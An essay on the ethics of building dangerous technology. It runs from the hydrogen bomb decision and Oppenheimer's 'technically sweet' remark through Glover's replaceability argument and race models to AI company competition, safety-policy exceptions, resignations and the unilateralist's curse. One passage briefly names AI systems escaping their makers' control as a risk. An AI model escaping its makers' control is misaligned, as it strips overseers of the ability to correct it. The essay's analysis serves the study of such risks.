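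Strauss had a stronger argument against a public renunciation. He doubted that the Soviet government would believe it, and he warned that if the United States reversed it during a crisis, the change might look like a declaration of hostile intent. He also noted that some of the advisers had themselves recommended research on the Super in June 1945.

Teller had made a more sweeping argument in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and scientists could only delay it by some years. This is the predictive form of the technological imperative. In 1950 he added that the scientists' job was to find out how the laws of nature work, and that the public and its representatives should decide whether to build a bomb. But if the only way to learn whether the Super worked was to explode one, scientists could not finish their job before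 the government had made much of its decision.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral distinction between the Super and atomic bombs, asking what difference it made whether one Super scorched 1,000 square miles or 143 atomic bombs did. Lee DuBridge, one of the six advisers, had a reasonable answer. He wrote that if America's moral position was already bad, the country should make it better rather than worse.

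Truman asked three officials for a recommendation. Lilienthal opposed the bomb and the defence secretary supported it, so the recommendation depended on the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer but could not see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 all three men, Lilienthal reluctantly, advised Truman to go ahead, and he agreed in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the weapon, although nobody yet knew how to make one that worked.

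### The idea of 1951

For the next year the work went badly. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, told Congress that a single hydrogen bomb might take as much scarce material as 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs. Ulam remembered that the results once drove Teller to tears, and that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad".

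Scientists were also hard to recruit. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Bradbury in February 1950 that developing the weapon was morally wrong. Richard Feynman turned down a long and urgent appeal from John Wheeler, his former teacher. Wheeler had joined after Niels Bohr asked him whether Europe would have stayed free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, Bethe agreed to consult on the project, though he still hoped the Super would prove impossible.

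Early in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a different approach that removed many of the technical obstacles. A weapon that had looked extravagant and possibly unworkable now looked practical and comparatively cheap. The commission called its experts to Princeton in June to discuss it. Dean later testified at Oppenheimer's hearing that everyone at the table left enthusiastic and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). Four days after the meeting, Dean committed the commission to a new plant, though it had no money in the budget for one.

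On 1 November 1952, the United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device, which released as much energy as about ten million tons of TNT.

### What Oppenheimer said in 1954

Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" in April 1954, while defending himself before a board that was deciding whether he should keep his security clearance. One of the charges was that he had obstructed work on the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress that he had supported it once it looked practical.

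On 13 April he told the board that the advisers of 1949 had opposed the Super because they "did not like the weapon", not because it was infeasible. Soon afterwards he said that, in his judgement, "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Debate over its use comes later, once the thing works. He said the atomic bomb had been like that. He added that he could not easily imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the advisers had known then what they knew by early 1951. He warned that some of his colleagues would disagree.

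Three days later Gordon Gray, the chairman of the board, pressed Oppenheimer on the point. Oppenheimer called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense, so one could argue that America should not want the bomb even if it could have it. He said the 1951 programme was so sweet "that you could not argue about that". This left the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon.

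Oppenheimer's famous remark described how a good design ended one argument and left another open, and in the full testimony in Polenberg it looks less like a confession that curiosity had defeated conscience. He also gave the best reason for distrusting this order of events. When Gray asked when his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had developed, he dated them to his realising that "we would tend to use any weapon we had". He agreed that developing a weapon was sharply distinct from committing oneself to use it, but said that America had not kept to this distinction in practice. If so, an argument postponed until after technical success may come too late. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after first testing one.

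### Why the opposition faded

Oppenheimer was far from the only scientist who changed sides. Galison and Bernstein reject the familiar picture of two fixed camps, and their account supports the following outline.

| | During the war | Late 1945 | 1947 to September 1949 | October 1949 to January 1950 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted it in 1951 |
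| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if others also renounced it | Worked on it from 1950 |
| Bethe | No objection | No objection | No objection | Against | Consulted on it, then joined |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For | For |
| Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to tests in 1954 |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

The last set of changes may have happened because technical attraction overrode morality. The mood at Princeton and Oppenheimer's choice of words support this explanation, but the dates do not fit it very well. Truman made his decision thirteen months before Teller and Ulam reported their idea. Fermi was already working on the problem in 1950, when his own calculations made it look hopeless, and Bethe had begun to help because of the Korean War.

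Even the breakthrough of 1951 is ambiguous evidence that scientists worked on the bomb because the problem was solvable. It made the problem more attractive, but it also made the threat more serious, because if Americans could find a practical design, Soviet scientists probably could too. Bethe had always said that he might work on the bomb if the Soviet Union seemed likely to get it, and Galison and Bernstein think his reasoning may have been typical.

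Another explanation is that the moral case against the Super had rested partly on technical doubt. A weapon is easier to give up if it may not be worth having. In December 1949 DuBridge estimated that about thirty atomic bombs could do as much damage as one Super to any realistic target, and that a Super would use enough material and reactor time to make eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, he thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the same destruction, which was a small gain compared with the risk of mass slaughter.

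The six advisers who wanted an unqualified renunciation had weighed the weapon's danger against its military advantage, and the 1951 design increased that advantage. Oppenheimer could therefore truthfully say both that infeasibility was not their reason for opposing the Super and that they would have written a different report had they known more. But a better design should not have won over anyone who believed the weapon was evil in any light, and if anything should have worried them more. Fermi had signed a statement calling it evil and worked on it anyway, so technical doubt cannot explain why he changed sides.

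The remaining explanation, that Soviet progress and the president's order settled the matter, fits the decision itself best. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side had much effect on Truman and Acheson, who were already inclined to build the weapon. The order also changed what the advisers thought they could properly say. Oppenheimer testified that their later reports on the programme never again mentioned the moral and political issues, so they had stopped raising them well before the design became "technically sweet".

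Fear of the Soviet Union does not fully explain support for the Super either, because people who shared that fear disagreed about whether the weapon would make them safer. The Soviet test of 1949 prompted Lawrence to campaign for it and made Conant its leading opponent. Both men took the Soviet threat seriously, but Conant thought that relying on bigger bombs would give the West a false sense of security and weaken the case for conventional forces in Europe.

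On this evidence, America built the bomb because of the threat and the order, and technical doubts had made it easier for the advisers to agree to oppose it. The attraction of the problem probably mattered most after 1951, when it made scientists willing to work faster and complain less. That is a smaller role than the quotation suggests, but the project had badly needed willing physicists, since it could not recruit enough of them in 1950.

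### The test that could have waited

Oppenheimer kept looking for a way to avoid the weapon after he had called it sweet. In 1952 he served on a panel that Acheson had set up to study arms control, with Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel tried to prevent the first full-scale test, planned for that autumn, and to have all such tests banned.

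It drew on the same facts that Fermi and Rabi had used in 1949. Nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test from a distance. A ban on testing would therefore stop the weapon without inspectors in anyone's laboratories. But an agreement was more likely before either side had succeeded, because once the United States had a working device, a ban would require the Soviet Union to accept being behind.

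The proposal found no support in Washington. Truman separately wanted a much shorter delay, to keep the test out of the presidential election, but the commission's advisers thought even a brief postponement would be too wasteful. The device exploded three days before the vote. The project had been easy to leave alone in 1948, but with the ships, instruments and crews now in the Pacific, a week's delay would have been expensive.

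Herbert York, the first director of the second weapons laboratory that Teller had campaigned for, later tried to work out what the United States would have lost if it had followed the advice of 1949 to hold back and the Soviet Union had gone ahead regardless. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he supposed that the Soviet Union would still have tested its partly thermonuclear device in August 1953. That device yielded only a few hundred kilotons, and the United States already had an all-fission bomb of 500 kilotons. York assumed that the test would have alarmed the Americans into a crash programme of their own.

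In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would then have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it did, and the United States would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956. York thought a lag of a few months would hardly have mattered, because a country needs several years to turn a first test into a large stock of weapons. He thought the Soviet bomb would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958, after an American one, because Soviet scientists would have had no American explosion to spur them on and no fallout to analyse.

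York concluded that the disaster many people feared from restraint was almost certainly imaginary. He thought delay might have left the problem to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, but he put the chance of an agreement at much less than even. He still thought an agreement would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

York wrote with knowledge that nobody had in 1949, and his argument depends on the Americans detecting the Soviet test and reacting quickly. Later evidence also counts against the hope of leading by example. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. This weakens the six advisers' argument more than York's, since both of his scenarios already assume that the Soviet Union would not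 reciprocate. If York is right, the United States could safely have held back for several years even if the Soviet Union did not.

### Geoffrey Hinton and artificial intelligence

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, has twice used Oppenheimer's language to explain why he did his research. In 2015 Nick Bostrom asked him why he did it if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Raffi Khatchadourian reported the exchange in *The Doomsday Invention*, an article for The New Yorker.

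When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told Cade Metz of The New York Times that he used to answer such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about doing what is technically sweet. Metz added that Hinton no longer said this.

Hinton's view of the danger changed between 2015, when he did not expect AI to match people before 2070, and 2023, when he thought it might be much closer. The attraction of the problem was a good enough reason for him to work on it only while success seemed far away. Nearly the reverse happened to Oppenheimer, whose objections to the hydrogen bomb weakened when it became practical.

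Two remarks by Hinton are weak evidence about a whole profession, and attraction is harder to separate from profit in AI. The physicists of 1951 could not expect to get rich from the hydrogen bomb, but Hinton had sold a company to Google, and leading AI researchers can earn fortunes. Hinton also gave a reason besides sweetness. In the 2023 interview he said that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have.

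## The argument that someone else will build it

Hinton's "normal excuse" is an example of the replaceability argument, the claim that one's own abstention changes nothing because someone else would do the same thing. In steps, it runs:

1. A rival will build the technology.
2. My abstaining will not change that.
3. So abstaining does no good.
4. So I may build it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover noted that the same reasoning would excuse hired killers and torturers, since someone else is always willing to do those jobs. Most people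 don't take the argument seriously in those cases, but Glover thought it was hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences, as he did.

### Will a rival build it anyway?

The first premise, that someone else will build the technology, is a forecast with a probability and a date, though people usually state it as a certainty. Suppose that if one developer abstains, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds the technology six months later. Abstaining then has a 90% chance of delaying the technology by six months and a 10% chance of preventing it altogether. If the technology would kill 10,000 people on average, that 10% chance saves 1,000 lives in expectation, not counting any benefit from the delay. So abstaining can do good even when a rival will very probably build the technology.

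A six-month delay may matter a lot or not at all, depending on whether anyone uses it to prepare a defence or negotiate a limit. If the technology would do more good than harm, the same reasoning counts against abstaining. But people who use the replaceability argument as an excuse have usually conceded that the world would be better off without the technology.

The chance that someone else builds the technology also depends on the number of rivals. If ten rivals each have a one in five chance of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is about 0.89. With two rivals at 0.9 each, it is 0.99. These calculations assume that rivals decide independently, which they rarely do. An actor who builds the technology shows that it works and may leak the method, as happened at Los Alamos, where the Soviet Union obtained it. The right comparison is therefore between how likely rivals are to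 build the technology if the actor abstains and how likely they are to build it if the actor goes ahead. The second probability is often higher.

Rivals may also be using the same argument. If two companies each build only because they expect the other to, both forecasts are correct, but either company would be wrong to claim that its own restraint would change nothing. Each could stop if it trusted the other to stop, which is a reason to seek coordinated restraint rather than keep building.

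### Does abstaining do any good?

Glover separated the claim that one person's act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a tiny one. He answered the second claim by imagining a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, though the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm.

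If each of a thousand researchers on a large project brings a weapon forward by about nine hours, together they bring it forward by about a year, and each is responsible for a share of that. But this reasoning doesn't hold when a researcher who refuses would be replaced by someone who contributes the same nine hours, because then the refusal doesn't delay the weapon.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. Glover credits the philosopher David Lyons with showing that a full description of the act must include that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone who would be replaced anyway took such jobs, and the answer is the same as for one person.

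Glover thought the better reply was to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do other useful work, which the rival candidate might not have done. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a deception every day, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. Some side effects also build on themselves, and Glover called these spirals. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who sells lowers confidence and prompts others to sell. A few refusals might likewise make the next ones easier.

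These effects are not always a clear reason to refuse the job. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, and says the effects might well favour taking the job in his case. He also concedes that nobody can say in advance where a spiral will start.

Fairness is a further reason not to build, whatever the outcome. Glover thought it unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to stay at home on election day, because that doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, replies that unfairness may be bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Breaking a shared restraint is unfair even on Glover's narrower view, because the companies that hold back lose customers to the one that builds.

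### Does that make it permissible?

Building the technology could still be wrong even if abstaining did no good. Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary brave person can refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie goes on to rule the world. Glover used the name "the Solzhenitsyn principle" for the idea that people should not themselves bring about an evil, even one that will happen anyway.

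Glover was sceptical of the view that a person should refuse to do harm even when others will do it anyway. In a story by Bernard Williams, a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and they offer to free nineteen if he shoots one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept. Glover replied that refusing keeps the traveller's hands clean at other people's expense, though he allowed that one can admire the character of a person who refuses and still think the refusal wrong.

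That objection has less force against the weapons scientist. If the traveller refuses, nineteen more people die, but a scientist whom an equally able colleague would replace usually gives up only a salary and some interesting work. If refusing changes nothing, people who care about what they take part in can refuse without harming anyone else. The objection is strong again only if refusing makes things worse.

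### The claim that a careful builder should get there first

Many AI developers argue that if they don't build the technology, a rival will build it more dangerously, so a careful builder should get there first. On this view, abstaining does harm. Even if someone else would build it, the argument holds only if the careful builder is safer, stays safer while hurrying, and doesn't make everyone else hurry so much that the benefit disappears.

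Suppose a rival working alone would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful builder working alone would have a 10 per cent chance. If the careful builder enters the field, both hurry, and their chances rise to 40 and 20 per cent. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 30 per cent, the same as if the careful builder had stayed out, even though the careful builder is half as likely as its rival to cause a disaster.

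*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such hurrying could go when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 0.3 chance of causing one. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skimping on safety.

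A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *e*, its enmity toward that rival. With enmity at 0, the team does not mind who wins, and with enmity at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own safety level alone.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both teams choose the same safety level, *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *dse*/μ. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by *d*, which is an expected loss of *d*/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(2*e*). If that figure is more than 1, both teams choose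 complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and it takes just enough precautions that its rival has no reason to try to win by taking fewer. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, again capped at 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

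The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 1, enmity 1 | μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | μ = 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Less enmity and a larger role for skill always make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent in the table rises to 80. The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

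These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or μ for real companies. The teams also have equal ambitions and equal scruples, so the model cannot show what happens when one is more careful by nature. Nor can any team drop out, though that option is simple to add. A team left alone has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety. If two teams that know nobody's capability race with enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and the outcome is worth 0.375 to each of them on average. If one leaves, the other succeeds for certain, which is worth 0.5 to the team that left, so that team does better by its own standards than if it had raced. With enmity at 1, leaving is worth nothing, so neither team would leave.

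*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, reports a more mixed result. In its model, teams choose repeatedly between slow, safe work and faster, risky work, and tend to copy whatever has worked best. When the prize is close and the risk is high, teams learn to be careful without any rules. When the risk is low, everyone does better by hurrying. Teams cut corners against their shared interest only when the risk is intermediate. But a disaster in this model wipes out only the careless team's winnings. That suits many commercial products, but not a system that could endanger everyone, because most of the harm from one team's carelessness would fall on others.

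### Races against rivals who were not running

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team is racing. In practice, people have to judge whether their rivals are racing, and they have made serious mistakes in doing so.

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. In early 1939, after the discovery of fission, he asked other physicists to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Within days, two German chemists wrote to their war ministry about nuclear explosives. Szilard then began to urge speed instead of secrecy and helped write Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

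*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) is about people who wrongly believed they were racing a rival. It recounts how Germany considered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb and decided against one in June 1942. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They were short of materials and workers, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The American project grew enormously after that, and its spending peaked at about 0.4 per cent of national income a year. Belfield thinks the scientists who pressed for it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is plausible but hard to check, since Britain was already working on a bomb.

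One reader objected that this judgement relies on hindsight. Scientists in 1940 could not rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest probability of one justified the work. Belfield agreed that the decision was defensible at the time. But a decision based on a small chance of a terrible outcome should change when that chance disappears.

Late in 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, could no longer justify working on the atomic bomb by the argument that someone else would build it. He had first tried to put the bomb out of his mind. In an article quoted by The Independent, he wrote that he feared somebody else would build it, and "the thought that I would do it did not occur". In remarks collected in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could see from the beginning that his being there was not really justified, but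 he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned that they had given up long before. His memoir, *Rotblat Account*, adds that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had remarked in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies.

Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for this reason, though many others had joined because of Germany. He reports that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity to see whether the calculations were right, the same attraction Oppenheimer described. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Few of these reasons for continuing depended on the race with Germany,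 which had been a good reason to start.

Rotblat's resignation almost certainly did not delay the bomb, as one would expect from the replaceability argument. It also had little chance to influence his colleagues, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The benefits of his resignation were the kinds of side effect that Glover had in mind, and they took years to appear. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

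The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America in August 1957, and in November an official panel warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961 at the latest. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He and a colleague did not join RAND's pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

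Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, had in fact chosen not to make the effort that a disarming attack would have required. The American build-up continued anyway. Belfield thinks secrecy helped the mistake last, because the government classified the new estimate above top secret and analysts who lost their clearances lost their influence.

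These cases do not show that fear of a race is usually mistaken. Another reader pointed out that Belfield had chosen two examples that fit his warning, and Belfield accepted that he had not tried to establish which kind of error is more common. American officials also made the opposite error, expecting the first Soviet atomic bomb to take far longer than it did. The Soviet Union was also working on a hydrogen bomb when the advisers of 1949 proposed that the United States renounce its own, though they had argued that atomic bombs would be enough to respond to a Soviet one.

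The lesson that people should find out about their rivals is compatible with the race model, in which knowledge makes teams take more risks, because the two concern different facts. Learning that a rival is close behind may encourage a team to cut corners, but a team that learns its rival isn't racing can take full precautions, as a team with a very large lead does in the model. Late in 1944 the Allies had information that their rival wasn't racing, but the project's leaders did not slow down.

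### Why the AI companies were founded

Several leading AI companies were founded on the belief that someone worse would otherwise win. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety left to found Anthropic. Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox* describes the industry, with some simplification, as a chain in which people started xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

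Each founder may have been right that the new company would be more careful than the old one. But each new company added a competitor, and in the race model an extra competitor usually raises the risk for everyone. OpenAI tried to allow for this in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing and help if a careful project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first. That promise only helps if OpenAI is willing to judge that a rival meets those conditions.

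Anthropic made a more recent version of the argument in a June 2026 post, quoted in Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* The company wrote that slowing the development of self-improving AI would be good, but that a slowdown might put everyone in more danger if it let the most reckless developers catch up. This is a reason to keep a lead, but it doesn't justify refusing to use any of that lead for safety. A company six months ahead can spend nearly six months on extra precautions before anyone overtakes it. Only a longer delay requires the agreement of rivals or a law that binds them all, such as the mandatory testing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

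### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

The replaceability argument also appears in the companies' safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

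The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. If a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add only a little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its commitment to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

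How much danger a second dangerous system adds depends on the kind of danger. If criminals can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, another model with the same ability may not help them much. But if the danger is that a system escapes its makers' control, each system adds a separate chance of disaster, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make one's own system safer. An exception that is reasonable for misuse is therefore much harder to defend for loss of control.

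Exceptions of this kind can also trigger one another. If one company relaxes its safeguards because it believes a rival has, the rival can cite that change and relax its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which teams gradually lower their precautions in response to one another. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this down, but it relies on OpenAI's own comparison. The missile gap showed that such comparisons can be wrong even when capable, hardworking people make them with access to secret information.

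### Should worried staff leave?

For employees, the "someone else" is the person who would take their job. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

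Anthropic can probably fill Coxon's old job easily, so his departure is likely to have little direct effect on its models. The effect on public debate was much larger. His announcement drew 169 million views within days, by paddo's count in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss him as self-interested. His resignation mattered mainly because he could publish his reasons, which Rotblat had to keep quiet. Its effect on the company is less clear. paddo notes that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

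Safety staff have a better case for staying. If a worried safety researcher leaves and a less worried one takes over, the company's models may become more dangerous. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because they must either let less conscientious people take their place or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He decided to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies from outside. He thinks that governments won't restrain AI development while only the companies can see how fast it is going, and that companies that agreed to hold back together would now risk prosecution under competition law.

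Yoshua Bengio, whose research, like Hinton's, underlies modern AI, went further in an open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their goal of making the next model easier to release. He also rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, arguing that no country or company is ready to safely build the systems they are racing to build.

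This last point does not fully answer the careful builder, because two companies can both be unprepared while one is much less dangerous than the other. It is a better answer to anyone who thinks that being the safer of two companies makes the work acceptable. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and invited readers to join that effort. But the invitation matters to the argument, because Glover's scientist has a stronger reason to refuse the weapons job if there is something better to do.

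The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* says that such a job may be the most useful one for some people, but that other roles could be extremely harmful, so anyone who takes a job there should be willing to leave. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that people listen to former employees, one of whom has testified to a Senate committee. Both considerations favour spending some time inside a company, but only for people who will actually leave if they conclude that their work does harm, and most of those at Los Alamos who had reason to leave stayed.

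Resignations can spiral in either direction, which complicates the choice. Public resignations might encourage others until a company has to change its plans. Or the worried staff might leave one by one, each time making it easier for those who remain to decide to continue. A large group that leaves together, or credibly threatens to, is much harder to replace than one person. The hydrogen bomb project struggled in 1950 because too few physicists would join it, and Belfield urges AI researchers to remember that they have the same power. They may not have it for long, because as AI systems do more of the programming, a company can more easily carry on without the people who refuse. Olson reports that Coxon said he had been doing very little of the programming himself because AI systems now did so much of it.

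## Release when any one actor can decide: the unilateralist's curse

When several groups can each release the same technology, it stays unreleased only if all of them hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many releases even if every group wants only what is best for everyone. They called the effect the unilateralist's curse. It arises because groups that judge the same release separately will sometimes misjudge it, and the most optimistic group can release the technology even if the others hold back. Greed and rivalry can make the effect worse.

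One of their examples is the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the weapon worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. In 1979 staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism. They thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the weapons, so they published it, and the four governments could no longer keep it secret.

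### The model in numbers

Suppose several actors are each deciding whether to release something whose true value to the world is −1 on some scale, so nobody should release it. None of them knows this value, and each estimates it with a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between −2 and 0. An actor releases if its estimate is above 0.

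A single actor makes this mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 0.16. The probability that all *N* actors avoid the mistake is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the probability of release is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or 16 per cent with one actor, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. The actors in the larger group are no more reckless, and their average estimate is still about −1. But release depends on the highest estimate, which among ten actors is typically about 1.5 above the truth.

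An actor that knows it is one of ten can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. To bring the risk back to 16 per cent, each of the ten has to require an estimate above about 1.1. This stricter threshold rarely prevents the release of something clearly worth releasing. If the true value is +1, the ten actors still release it more than 99 per cent of the time, because only one of them has to be convinced.

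| Actors | Chance of release, independent errors | Chance of release, half the error variance shared | Estimate each must demand to bring the risk back to 16%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 1.1 |

These thresholds apply to one project with a known value of −1. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the best threshold for actors who face a range of projects, good and bad, whose values average 0 and vary as much as the actors' errors in estimating them. That threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, so actors in even a small group should be much more cautious than an actor alone.

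### Ways to correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias.

Actors can remove many errors by talking to one another and pooling what they know. But they may not know who the others are, and when the dispute is about publishing a dangerous fact, telling more people is part of the danger. People also often disagree even after hearing all the evidence.

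An actor can instead correct its own estimate of a release's value. At an auction, the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much, so experienced bidders offer less than they think it is worth. An actor can similarly ask what a release would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. It can do this without communicating with them, but it has to guess how many there are, and few people can reliably do the reasoning.

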